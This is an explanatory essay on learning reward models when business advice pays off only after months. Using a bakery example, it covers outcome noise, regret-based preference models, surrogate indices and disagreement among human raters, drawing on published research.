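### What the noise costs

A standard formula gives the number of results needed to tell two actions apart, using a 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

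results per action ≈ 15.7 × outcome variance / (true difference)²

With A's outcome variance of 0.80 and a true difference of 0.1, this comes to about 1,250 results per action, before counting disagreement between judges. Doubling the variance doubles that number. A difference of 0.5 would need only about 50 results per action, so a developer with a few hundred results can detect large effects but not small ones.

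Random shocks add up over long horizons. If each month brings an independent shock with a variance of 0.067, the variance of the total is 0.20 after three months, 0.80 after twelve and 1.60 after twenty-four. Whether a longer wait makes advice harder to judge depends on how the benefit grows over time. Selling an unused oven brings in money once, so waiting two years instead of one doubles the variance around the same gain and doubles the number of results needed to detect it. Cheaper flour saves money every month, so its benefit also doubles over two years and the number of results needed falls by half.

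That calculation changes if shocks persist. If each shock affects every later month, as when a customer leaves in March and never returns, extending the horizon from twelve months to twenty-four multiplies the variance of the total by about 7.5. Even evaluating the flour advice then takes nearly twice as many results.

Adjusting past results to an average summer also reduces the number of results needed. If the adjustment removes 0.50 of A's outcome variance, about 470 results per action are enough instead of 1,250.

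Noise also shrinks the gaps that a model learns from comparisons. Suppose a judge sees one result for each of two pieces of advice and prefers the better result with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. If the results differ by 1 on average and each has a variance of 0.80, the gap between them has a variance of 1.60, and the chance that the judge prefers the better advice drops from 73% to about 68%. A model fitted to these judgments estimates a gap of 0.77 instead of 1. Gaps between steadier options, such as B and D, shrink much less, so a single noise scale β for all pairs can't restore the gaps' true relative sizes.

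### When the ranking comes out wrong

Symmetric noise shrinks a gap without reversing it, but business results are often lopsided, and that can reverse it. Suppose the assistant suggests bidding for a contract to supply a supermarket chain. The bid has a 5% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its mean value is 1.0. The alternative advice is certain to be worth 0.6. If a judge compares one result of each and picks the better one, the bid loses 95% of the comparisons.

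A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgments scores the bid below the safe advice by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The 95% confidence interval for the bid's score minus the safe advice's score runs from about −3.8 to −2.0 with 100 comparisons, and from −3.03 to −2.85 with 10,000. The extra data narrow the interval, but the ranking is still wrong.

The cause is that a comparison records which result was better but not by how much. The fit therefore learns which advice *usually* does better, whereas the developer wants to know which does better on average. Some owners would sensibly choose the sure 0.6, but the fit doesn't represent their caution either, because the gap would still be −2.94 if the contract were worth 2,000. Judges who sometimes pick the worse result make the problem milder without solving it. If they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the bid wins about 39% of comparisons, and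 the fit still ranks it lower, by 0.46. (Mixed opinions among raters can distort a ranking in a similar way.)

Numerical labels do better here, since a regression on actual values converges on the correct mean of 1.0, but it converges slowly. A sample of twenty results has a 36% chance of containing no successful bid, and reliably distinguishing the mean from 0.6 takes about 930 results. A rating scale with a ceiling also brings the bias back, because if judges can give at most 5, the bid averages 0.25 and again ranks below the safe advice.

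Outcome comparisons instead overrate advice that carries a small risk of disaster. An expansion on borrowed money that is worth 1.0 in 95% of cases and −20 in the rest has a mean value of −0.05, yet it beats the option with a guaranteed 0.6 in 95% of comparisons. This is the more dangerous error for owners. A policy trained on the resulting reward model would recommend the loan to everyone, and most of the results would seem to confirm the advice.

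### Judging the decision instead of the result

One solution is to ask judges about the quality of the decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for tasks with several steps, where people compare two short stretches of behaviour. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards collected along the way. Under that assumption, a judge can prefer buying a lottery ticket to keeping the money if the ticket happened to win.

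Their alternative is regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. Write V\*(s) for the expected total reward from situation s if every later decision is the best one, and Q\*(s, a) for the expected total if the agent takes action a now and decides optimally afterwards. A step that earns reward r and leads to situation s′ falls short of the best expectation by

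V\*(s) − [r + V\*(s′)]

This still includes luck, because a good decision can lead to a bad s′. The luck in the step is the difference between what it led to and what the action led to on average:

luck = [r + V\*(s′)] − Q\*(s, a)

Subtracting the luck from what happened cancels the actual result and leaves

regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

For a stretch of several steps, the regrets add up. Knox and colleagues then put the difference in regret into the same logistic formula that Bradley–Terry uses. In the supermarket example, the best available decision is worth 1.0 on average, which gives:

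| What happened | Result | Luck | Result minus luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid succeeds | 20 | 19 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bid fails | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Safe advice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Judges who follow this rule prefer the bid about 60% of the time whether or not it succeeded, and a model fitted to their judgments recovers the true gap of 0.4.

Knox and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. If judges compare stretches by regret, a model built on that assumption and given unlimited comparisons covering every possible pair will find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof works because optimal stretches have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked stretches show which actions are optimal in each situation. The result holds whether judges are noisy or perfectly consistent.

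Partial return has no such guarantee. In the counterexample, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Consistent judges rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whatever the size of the prize. Their judgments are therefore the same for a prize of 11, which makes the risk worth taking, and a prize of 9, which does not. The paper compares this with utility theory, in which preferences between outcomes that are certain show only their order, and preferences between gambles are needed to show how much better one outcome is than another.

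Partial return can also fail even when outcomes involve no chance. When tasks vary in length, adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged but can change the best policy from one that finishes quickly to one that never finishes. When each stretch has a single step, as is usual in training language models, the comparisons don't show how heavily to discount later rewards. A developer who cares about results in month twelve has to supply that discount separately.

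The researchers tested the effect of chance in small simulated grids where some squares paid one of two amounts with equal probability and a safe square paid 50. They learned rewards under each assumption from 3,000 comparisons generated under that assumption. The regret assumption led to near-optimal behaviour in all ten grids of every condition. With a risky square that paid 1,000 or −50, the partial return assumption failed in all ten grids, even with noisy judgments. With 100 or −1,000, it failed when judgments were consistent and succeeded when they were noisy, because the frequency of each preference then gives some information about the size of the payments. It also succeeded with 1 or −50, where the risky square was plainly worse than the safe one, and with 100 or −1, where the average of 49.5 almost equalled the safe payment.

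The evidence from real people comes from a delivery game with no randomness, so it doesn't show that people ignore luck. Fifty online workers learned how the game awarded points, then gave 1,812 preferences between short routes. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.69. Assuming that preferences follow partial return reduced the loss to 0.62, and assuming that they follow regret reduced it to 0.57. These losses correspond to giving the workers' actual choices a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret assumption also led to near-optimal driving more often, while with 180 or more both assumptions always did. Regret did better because it counts the situation at the end of a route, such as being close to the goal, as well as the points collected so far. This is encouraging for delayed outcomes, since it suggests that people give credit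 for a good position before it earns any points.

Knox and colleagues also state that their approach assumes judges can recognise good decisions, which will be less true where the judges lack expertise. This is a serious problem for business advice. Nobody knows Q\* for bread subscriptions, so a judge who rates the decision is giving a forecast, which replaces the outcome randomness in the label with the judge's own ignorance. If the judge hears only the assistant's case for the advice, the label will also reward persuasive optimism, the weakness that Liang and colleagues found in foresight ratings. Assuming that judgments reflect regret is also risky when judges in fact reward results. In simulations without chance, fitting regret to judgments based on partial return did worse than fitting partial return to judgments based on regret.

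### Teaching raters which question to answer

Judges might be persuaded to disregard the result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of moving people towards a chosen criterion, including displaying values and training. Showing people each route's partial return or regret clearly shifted their preferences towards the measure shown, but this method requires knowing the true rewards. Teaching people to calculate the measure themselves also worked in the game they trained on, with ten people per group. When people trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate.

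Changing the wording of the question takes the least effort of the three approaches. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them only slightly towards regret.

Only one of these experiments involved chance. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so a sensible choice could end badly. Each group again had ten people. The question about decision-making produced a small shift towards regret that was not statistically significant, and the reward functions learned from the answers were not consistently better. Another question asked people which path they would "prefer to start with". The researchers had designed it to make people take the outcome into account, but it produced a statistically significant shift towards regret. With groups this small,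 the results don't establish that wording alone gets people to discount luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgments of both partial return and regret, because partial return ranks winning a lottery above losing it, while regret counts buying the ticket as a mistake. For the bakery, a judge could rate how the year went and, separately, whether the advice was sound given what was known at the time. If the two ratings diverge, luck may have played a large part. The extra question adds little time to a year's wait.

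### Simulating the outcome

Judges still have to wait twelve months to see the result unless someone simulates it, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiments. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy, a language model generates the consequence, and a judge then compares two such interactions. In one test, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 of these comparisons and optimised a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, against it. True utility, on the same scale as in their human study, was 0.18. When training instead used ratings given before the outcome, true utility was −0.71, although those ratings were close to the maximum.

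The simulator's quality mattered less than one might expect. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model reduced utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture processes with several stages, and a year of trading involves many stages.

They also prove that longer hindsight brings judgments closer to those of someone who sees the entire future. With N steps of hindsight and a discount factor γ per step, the unseen part of the value is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference in value between two policies. If each step is a month, the unseen part after twelve months can be up to 25% of that difference when γ is 0.9 and up to 88% when γ is 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the distant future matters.

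Simulation can also be repeated, which helps when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Averaging 100 simulated summers for A would cut the outcome variance from 0.80 to 0.008. But if the simulator's average for beach stalls differs from the true average by an error with a variance of 0.20, every simulated summer shares that error, and running more of them would not reduce it. The method therefore replaces outcome randomness with epistemic uncertainty about the simulator. A judge who sees only one simulated result for the supermarket bid will usually see a failure, so the biased ranking returns. Showing the judge all 100 results, including the five or so successes, would avoid this.

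### Using early results

Real early results can also shorten the wait. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later one, such as eight weeks of subscription cancellations in place of the year's result. The crudest version multiplies the early effect by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes how technology companies handle this problem, calls this an "autosurrogate". A bakery could estimate its annual profit this way by multiplying its first-quarter profit by four, but the same calculation would mislead an ice-cream stall, whose sales are seasonal.

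A surrogate index makes better use of the early data. The developer takes old records that contain both early and final results and fits a function μ(S, X), the expected final result given the early measurements S and the known circumstances X. New cases then need only their early measurements:

estimated final result of an action = average of μ(S, X) over the cases that took it

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) attributes the method to Athey and colleagues and lists three assumptions. First, nothing unrecorded in the new trial may influence both who takes the action and their results. Second, once the early measurements and circumstances are known, knowing who took the action must not further improve predictions of the final result. Third, the relation between early and final results must be the same in the old records as in the new trial.

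When these conditions hold, the index is available sooner than the final result and is less noisy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains that the index discards variation in the long-term outcome that is irrelevant to the action's effect. The study later compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months, and from the second month on, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. The benefit therefore came from learning how early signals relate to the final result, not just from measuring early.

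Suppose that early figures for beach stalls capture a quarter of the outcome variance. An index label then has a variance of 0.20 instead of 0.80. But μ is itself an estimate, and for this particular advice it may be wrong by an amount with a variance of, say, 0.05. Each label for the advice contains the same error, so averaging cannot remove it:

| Number of results | Error variance, final results (0.80/n) | Error variance, surrogate index (0.20/n + 0.05) |
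|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.052 |

With fewer than twelve final results, the surrogate is more accurate, and it is available nine months sooner if the early figures cover three months. Final results are more accurate once there are more than twelve of them. The surrogate replaces outcome randomness with epistemic uncertainty about the link between early and final results. A reward model that counts index labels as outcomes will leave out this uncertainty and become far too confident.

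Comparing two actions cancels the error they share, but it doesn't help when one action changes the link between the early measure and the final result, which the second assumption rules out. A bakery that gives away bread in its first month will have high early customer numbers, but many of those customers will leave once they have to pay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a related failure caused by hidden differences between people. If skilled owners have both strong openings and strong years, the old records make a strong opening look more effective than it is, and the index overestimates the effect of any advice that produces one. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, advice improves the early measure but makes the final result worse.

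Developers can use early and late results together. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) did this in *Impatient Bandits* for podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the goal is a listener's engagement over 60 days. Their model starts with an estimate for each show and updates it as each day's listening data arrives. It learns how early days relate to later ones from the complete histories of older shows. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate remains, unlike methods that treat early results as a perfect substitute for late ones. They report large benefits from a live trial, and Spotify now uses the approach in its recommender.

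The earlier paper, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), represents uncertainty about a show's average engagement on each day as a normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. If the long-term reward weights the days by w, the estimate of its mean is wᵀμ, with epistemic variance wᵀΣw. Days that no listener has reached yet contribute to that variance to the extent that earlier days don't predict them.

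This limits how much early data can reduce uncertainty about bread subscriptions. Suppose that, across different kinds of advice, average eight-week results have a correlation of 0.5 with average one-year results. Even if thousands of bakeries reported their eight-week figures, C's epistemic variance would fall only from 0.80 to 0.60. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues make the general point that this part of the uncertainty takes time to resolve, however many people receive the recommendation. Spotify can learn the link between early and later results from a large stock of completed 60-day histories, but an assistant for small businesses needs histories six times as long, and it has none for advice that nobody has yet followed.

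### Dividing a late result among earlier steps

The result after a year also reflects many events that followed the advice. Return redistribution, a technique from reinforcement learning, divides a late reward among the steps that led to it. At each step, a second model predicts the final result from everything known so far, and the step's share is the change in that prediction. Together with the initial prediction, these changes add up to the final result.

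Suppose a bakery's predicted result is 0.40 before it follows any advice. The prediction rises to 0.60 when the owner decides to open a beach stall and to 1.10 after a hot June, then falls to 0.90 when a rival opens nearby. The final result is 1.20. The decision accounts for 0.20 of the 0.80 increase, and later events account for the other 0.60. Knox and colleagues separate an action's expected value from its luck in the same way. A developer who trains only on the decision's share would label this stall 0.20 whether or not June was hot.

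That label is only as accurate as the prediction model. If the records contain no subscription bakeries, the prediction may stay at 0.40 when an owner starts selling bread by subscription. If the subscribers then stay and the year ends at 1.20, the whole gain of 0.80 goes to later months, as if it were luck, and the decision gets no credit.

Developers can test for this because luck averages zero. If the later changes for one kind of advice keep averaging above zero, the prediction model is underrating that advice. But those changes contain the outcome randomness that the method removed from the label, so the test needs many results. For beach stalls, detecting an error of 0.1 would take about 630 complete results, each of which takes a year.

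## Disagreement among the people who judge

A year after the bakery follows advice B and opens on Sundays, the result is known, but judges still disagree about whether the extra profit was worth the owner's lost Sundays. Rater variance makes up 0.80 of B's total variance of 1.00. This disagreement has several causes, each needing a different remedy, but developers often treat it as label noise and average it away.

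### What produces the spread

Part of the spread in ratings comes from judges' own inconsistency from one day to the next. Judges who rate the advice on the day it is given may want the same things for the bakery but forecast different Sunday sales. Some may know that the owner's husband had to cut his own working hours, while others have seen only the accounts. One may take "good advice" to mean profitable advice, and another to mean advice that improved the owner's life. Judges who agree on all the facts and on what "good advice" means may still value money and rest differently.

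The invented numbers below divide B's rater variance among these causes, assuming that they are independent so that their variances add up.

| Cause of the spread in B's ratings | Rated on the day | Rated after a year | Rated after a year, with the same file and a clearer question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' own inconsistency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Different forecasts | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Different information | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
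| Different readings of the question | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Different values | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Once the outcome is known, nobody has to guess Sunday sales, so the disagreement over forecasts drops to zero. The zero is a slight simplification, because judges can still disagree about how the year would have gone with the bakery closed on Sundays, which the accounts don't show. Giving every judge the same file removes differences in information, and better instructions remove differences in interpretation. The last 0.40 would remain after another year of accounts or another thousand raters, because more data can show what people value but not whose values the assistant should follow.

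### People who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured how consistently individuals score similar items in two public datasets with 100-point scales. They counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, where people rate conversations with AI systems, and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

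The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to the same item. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, answers from people with no real opinion, and 32% to be constructed preferences, formed on the spot from whatever seems important. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. But a judge with no opinion on a 2% saving on flour will also enter a number if the form requires one.

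Averaging may not remove this kind of noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and filtering out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings could be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

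Asking the same judge to rate an answer again cannot show whether judges interpret the question differently, because a judge who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will do so every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the question when judges interpret it differently, and modelling groups of judges separately when their values differ. For the bakery, a developer could replace "Was this good advice?" with "Did profit rise?" and "Was the extra profit worth the lost Sundays?". Judges should mostly agree on the first question, and disagreement on the second should reflect their values.

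Raters also use scales differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored eight AI systems on 290 items, and their average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Such differences in generosity cancel when one person compares two options, but the annotators also favoured different systems, and comparing options doesn't remove that disagreement. The differences between systems were highly significant when tested against the residual noise (variance ratio 18.6), but not when tested against the annotators' differing views of the systems (0.59). The second test is the right one for predicting other people's preferences, so the scores don't identify a best system.

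Agreement also depends on the format of the question. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, reports more agreement when people compare two items than when they score one at a time. Rank correlations between each annotator and the group ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. This is a reason to prefer comparisons, but they don't record how much better one option is, as in the case of the supermarket bid.

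### How much disagreement is systematic

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of AI answers. Leaving out pairs on which everyone saw at most a slight difference, it found opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Answer length was a cause in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. An unclear request was a cause in about a fifth of the disputes in each dataset, and errors in the answers were a cause in 14% and 24% respectively. The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

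This is good evidence that most disputes have a sensible explanation, but weaker evidence that raters hold stable preferences, because a rater who chose the short answer may have been in a hurry that day. Establishing stability requires asking the same person again, and the most widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied how annotators read and found that re-reading was associated with agreement, and longer reading paths that loop back with disagreement. These associations can't show whether a particular dispute came from doubt or from a difference of opinion.

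The choice of raters also affects the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two pools of people who labelled MultiPref, crowdworkers and screened experts. Two people from each pool labelled each item. On the 2,885 items where each pool agreed internally, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all items. A ranking of six AI models still came out the same with either pool's labels, because most item-level differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha suspects that the choice of pool has more effect on reward models, which learn from individual items, but did not test this.

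The 9.2% could arise by chance even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. If every person in both pools independently preferred the same answer with a probability of 0.8, two pools of two people each would choose opposite winners on 11% of the items where each pool agreed internally. Distinguishing a difference between the populations from chance in who judged each item would require larger pools.

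### Neither missing knowledge nor chance

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of counting rater disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, and trains one output of a text classifier to predict it. It estimates epistemic uncertainty separately, from the differences between several prediction heads. On restaurant reviews, the output trained on disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.29 to 0.36 for standard methods. An output trained on disagreement should do better on this measure. The result shows that models can learn when people find a text hard to judge, but not that their disagreement is a form of chance.

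Suppose 60% of raters value the outcome of Sunday opening at +1 and 40% value it at −2. With 100 raters, the standard error of the estimated 60% is about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about half a point. The extra labels reduce epistemic uncertainty about the distribution of opinion. The variance of that distribution stays at 2.16 however many raters are added, so it is not epistemic.

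Disagreement among judges also differs from the weather because a judge who values her Sundays will probably say so every time someone asks. Her judgment looks random only because the developer drew her at random or didn't record who she was. The developer can also change the distribution of judgments by recruiting different people, which wouldn't affect the weather. If a share p of the pool values Sunday opening at +1 and the rest at −2, the average is 3p − 2. This is negative for the pool above and positive when more than two-thirds are in favour. Recruiting more accountants and fewer parents could therefore turn a bad rating into a good one, even if the same thing happened to the bakery.

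### When votes and averages conflict

The average value of Sunday opening in the 60–40 pool is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

so staying closed on Sundays, with a value of 0 for everybody, is better on average. But if each rater votes for the option they prefer, Sunday opening wins 60 to 40. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores it above staying closed by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same if the 40% valued the outcome at −200.

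Noisy votes can contain some information about how strongly people feel. If each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, those who value Sunday opening at +1 vote for it 73% of the time and those who value it at −2 vote for it 12% of the time. Sunday opening then wins 48.6% of the votes, and the fitted gap is −0.05, which has the correct sign. However, distinguishing 48.6% from an even split takes about 10,000 votes, and the correction works only if people vote more consistently the more strongly they feel.

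Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem in general. They define hidden context as anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the identity of the rater. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of options, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda count:

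Borda count of a = average probability that a rater prefers a to another option

Borda count is an old voting rule, and the ranking it gives to two options can depend on which others are available. Suppose raters also consider opening on Sunday mornings only, which costs more in wages than it earns. The 60% rank it last. The 40% prefer it to opening all day but like staying closed best. The Borda counts are then:

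| Option | Preferred to opening all day | Preferred to mornings only | Preferred to staying closed | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open all day | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Open mornings only | 40% | – | 0% | 0.20 |
| Stay closed | 40% | 100% | – | 0.70 |

Staying closed now ranks first, and the fitted gap of 0.4 in favour of opening all day becomes a gap of about 0.3 against it, although nobody has changed their mind about either option. The new ranking agrees with the averages in this case, but only because an unpopular option was added. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer opening only in the mornings to staying closed, the Borda count of staying closed would fall to 0.40 and opening all day would win again.

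The ranking by Borda count does match the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option and the distribution of that variation is reasonably regular. Advice rarely meets this condition because some suggestions divide people more than others. Sunday opening, for example, divides people far more than cheaper flour does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

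### Learning a distribution of rewards

Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of rewards for each option instead of one number. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ². For each comparison in which a rater preferred a to b, training minimises

Loss = −log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible reward values. The spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it can stay wide however many labels arrive.

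The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured r², the share of the variation in rewards that the model's input explains. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The drop shows that the method detected the mixture of criteria without data on which criterion each rater had used.

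Detecting disagreement is easier than finding the average reward. Suppose staying closed has a fixed reward of 0. A normal distribution that gives Sunday opening a 60% chance of beating it must have a positive mean, about a quarter of its standard deviation. The method would therefore still rate Sunday opening as good on average, although the true average is −0.2. For delayed outcomes, hidden context also includes luck, so a wide distribution would not distinguish beach stalls (A) from Sunday opening (B).

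Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a related model on every rater's label, including whether the rater called the preference slight or significant. They used AUROC to test how well models detect disputed pairs. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.62 and their version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 0.55. A model that instead predicted the distribution of raters' scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models did better than ordinary ones but would still miss many disputes.

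### One reward, raters of different reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares the same reward and that people differ in how reliably they choose the better answer:

P(rater prefers a to b) = σ( s(x) × (r(a) − r(b)) )

Here x describes the rater, for example by age, education and familiarity with language models, and s(x) is that rater's "rationality". A large s means that the rater nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward. A rater with s = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative s tends to pick the worse answer. The method estimates s and r in alternating steps and gives a confidence interval for each reward:

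estimated reward ± 1.96 × standard error

In simulations where the method's assumptions held, the 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value about 92% to 95% of the time. On 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, the method gave higher rationality scores to people somewhat familiar with language models than to the baseline group, and lower scores to people unsure whether they had used one. The intervals can prevent false precision. For example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data did not show which review was better.

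The intervals for the rationality scores are probably too narrow. The method treats the comparisons as independent, but they came from about 1,500 people who each made roughly 28, and one person's choices tend to be similar.

Assuming that raters share one reward is sensible when they are forecasting. If the question is whether bread subscriptions will make money, some raters know more about bakeries than others, and the model should learn to rely on them. The assumption is a poor one for the lost Sundays, because if parents of young children mostly oppose Sunday opening, the method can only treat their votes as errors and lower their rationality score. That would also reduce the weight of their votes on flour and beach stalls. Liu and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that give each rater a separate reward model.

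The confidence interval measures epistemic uncertainty about the shared reward. With enough votes, it becomes very narrow even for Sunday opening, which 40% of the raters still oppose. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of disagreement.

### Whether a model's uncertainty tracks disagreement

A model's own confidence may not show how much raters disagree. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial content moderation model on 142,658 online comments. For each comment, the dataset records the share of human raters who called it toxic, and disagreement is greatest when that share is 50%. Yadav used how close the model's predicted probability was to 50% to identify the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. The AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model was often confident about sarcastic comments on which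 raters were split.

Yadav also asked the model narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult, a threat or obscene. Averaging the model's uncertainty over six such questions raised the AUROC to 0.75. Without the extra questions, the confidence of two specialist toxicity models reached 0.75 and 0.77 on a sample of 435 comments, compared with 0.56 for the cheap model's confidence, but both had trained on the same collection of comments. On hate-speech data from another platform, the advantage of the extra questions disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.52.

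The equivalent for business advice would be to ask the model separately about profit, the owner's free time and the effect on employees. This might identify Sunday opening as contested, but Yadav's results suggest that the method works only if the questions match what people disagree about.

Disagreement is also different from the expected loss of a decision. In Yadav's main example, leaving a toxic comment up has a loss of 5, removing a harmless one has a loss of 1, and asking a person has a loss of 0.5. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, so asking a person doesn't help. If only a fifth do, the raters disagree less, but the better automatic choice is still removal, with an expected loss of 0.8, so asking a person reduces the loss by 0.3. The model's confidence was better than the narrower questions at identifying cases with high expected loss,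 but Yadav attributes this to a lucky match between its miscalibrated probabilities and the losses chosen for this example.

### Averaging, modelling groups or protecting the worst-off

Once a developer has found real differences in values, the reward model still needs a rule for dealing with them. Suppose the bakery could also open on two Sundays a month:

| Option | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average | Value to the worse-off group |
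|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open every Sunday | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.20 | −2.0 |
| Open two Sundays a month | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.28 | −0.5 |
| Stay closed on Sundays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a majority vote, the owner would open every Sunday. Averaging would mean opening two Sundays a month, and protecting the worse-off group would mean staying closed. A model of the groups would recommend opening every Sunday if the owner shares the majority's values and staying closed if the owner shares the minority's.

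Averaging, unlike voting, takes into account how strongly people feel. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions assistant learns from mostly well-off students, who would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. It learns from their comparisons to leave the grants out. An average would keep them in, because they matter greatly to the students who need them. But averaging assumes that one person's −2 means the same as another's, which is doubtful when raters use scales so differently. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the 40% rated two Sundays a month at −1.3 instead of −0.5, that option's average would fall below zero and staying closed would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

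Modelling groups separately is the natural choice when each owner can receive different advice. The free Sundays belong to the owner, so there is little reason to average her wishes with a stranger's. As with the awning colours, epistemic uncertainty increases because each group has fewer labels. Modelling groups also can't settle a decision that affects several people who want different things, such as two co-owners.

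Protecting the worst-off group makes most sense for such shared decisions, especially when a loss would be severe and the same people would keep losing under majority rule. In a gamble like the supermarket bid, an owner who loses once may win the next time, but an employee who loses her Sundays is not compensated by a colleague's bonus. However, protecting the worst-off group also lets a very small group block an option that helps everyone else. Sampling error makes this worse. If ten groups each have a true average of 0 and are each represented by five raters with a variance of 0.80, the lowest of the ten estimated averages will be about −0.6 on average. The rule would then reject a harmless option because one group's sample was unfavourable by chance.

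Modelling groups and protecting the worst-off both require knowing who gave each label. Jha had to leave out two of the four datasets considered, because PRISM has only one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2's published scores did not identify the annotators. Judges of a year-old outcome are hard to replace, since few people know the business well enough to rate the outcome. A developer who stores only the judges' average rating may be unable to recover the individual ratings later.

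## What the common uncertainty estimates measure

Developers can attach an uncertainty estimate to a predicted reward in several ways. Some methods measure how far the predictions of several plausible models differ, and others train one model to predict how widely the labels will spread. If both worked perfectly on numerical labels, they would give these variances for the bakery's four options:

| Advice | Spread between plausible models | Predicted spread of labels |
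|---|---|---|
| A: beach stall | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B: open on Sundays | 0.10 | 0.90 |
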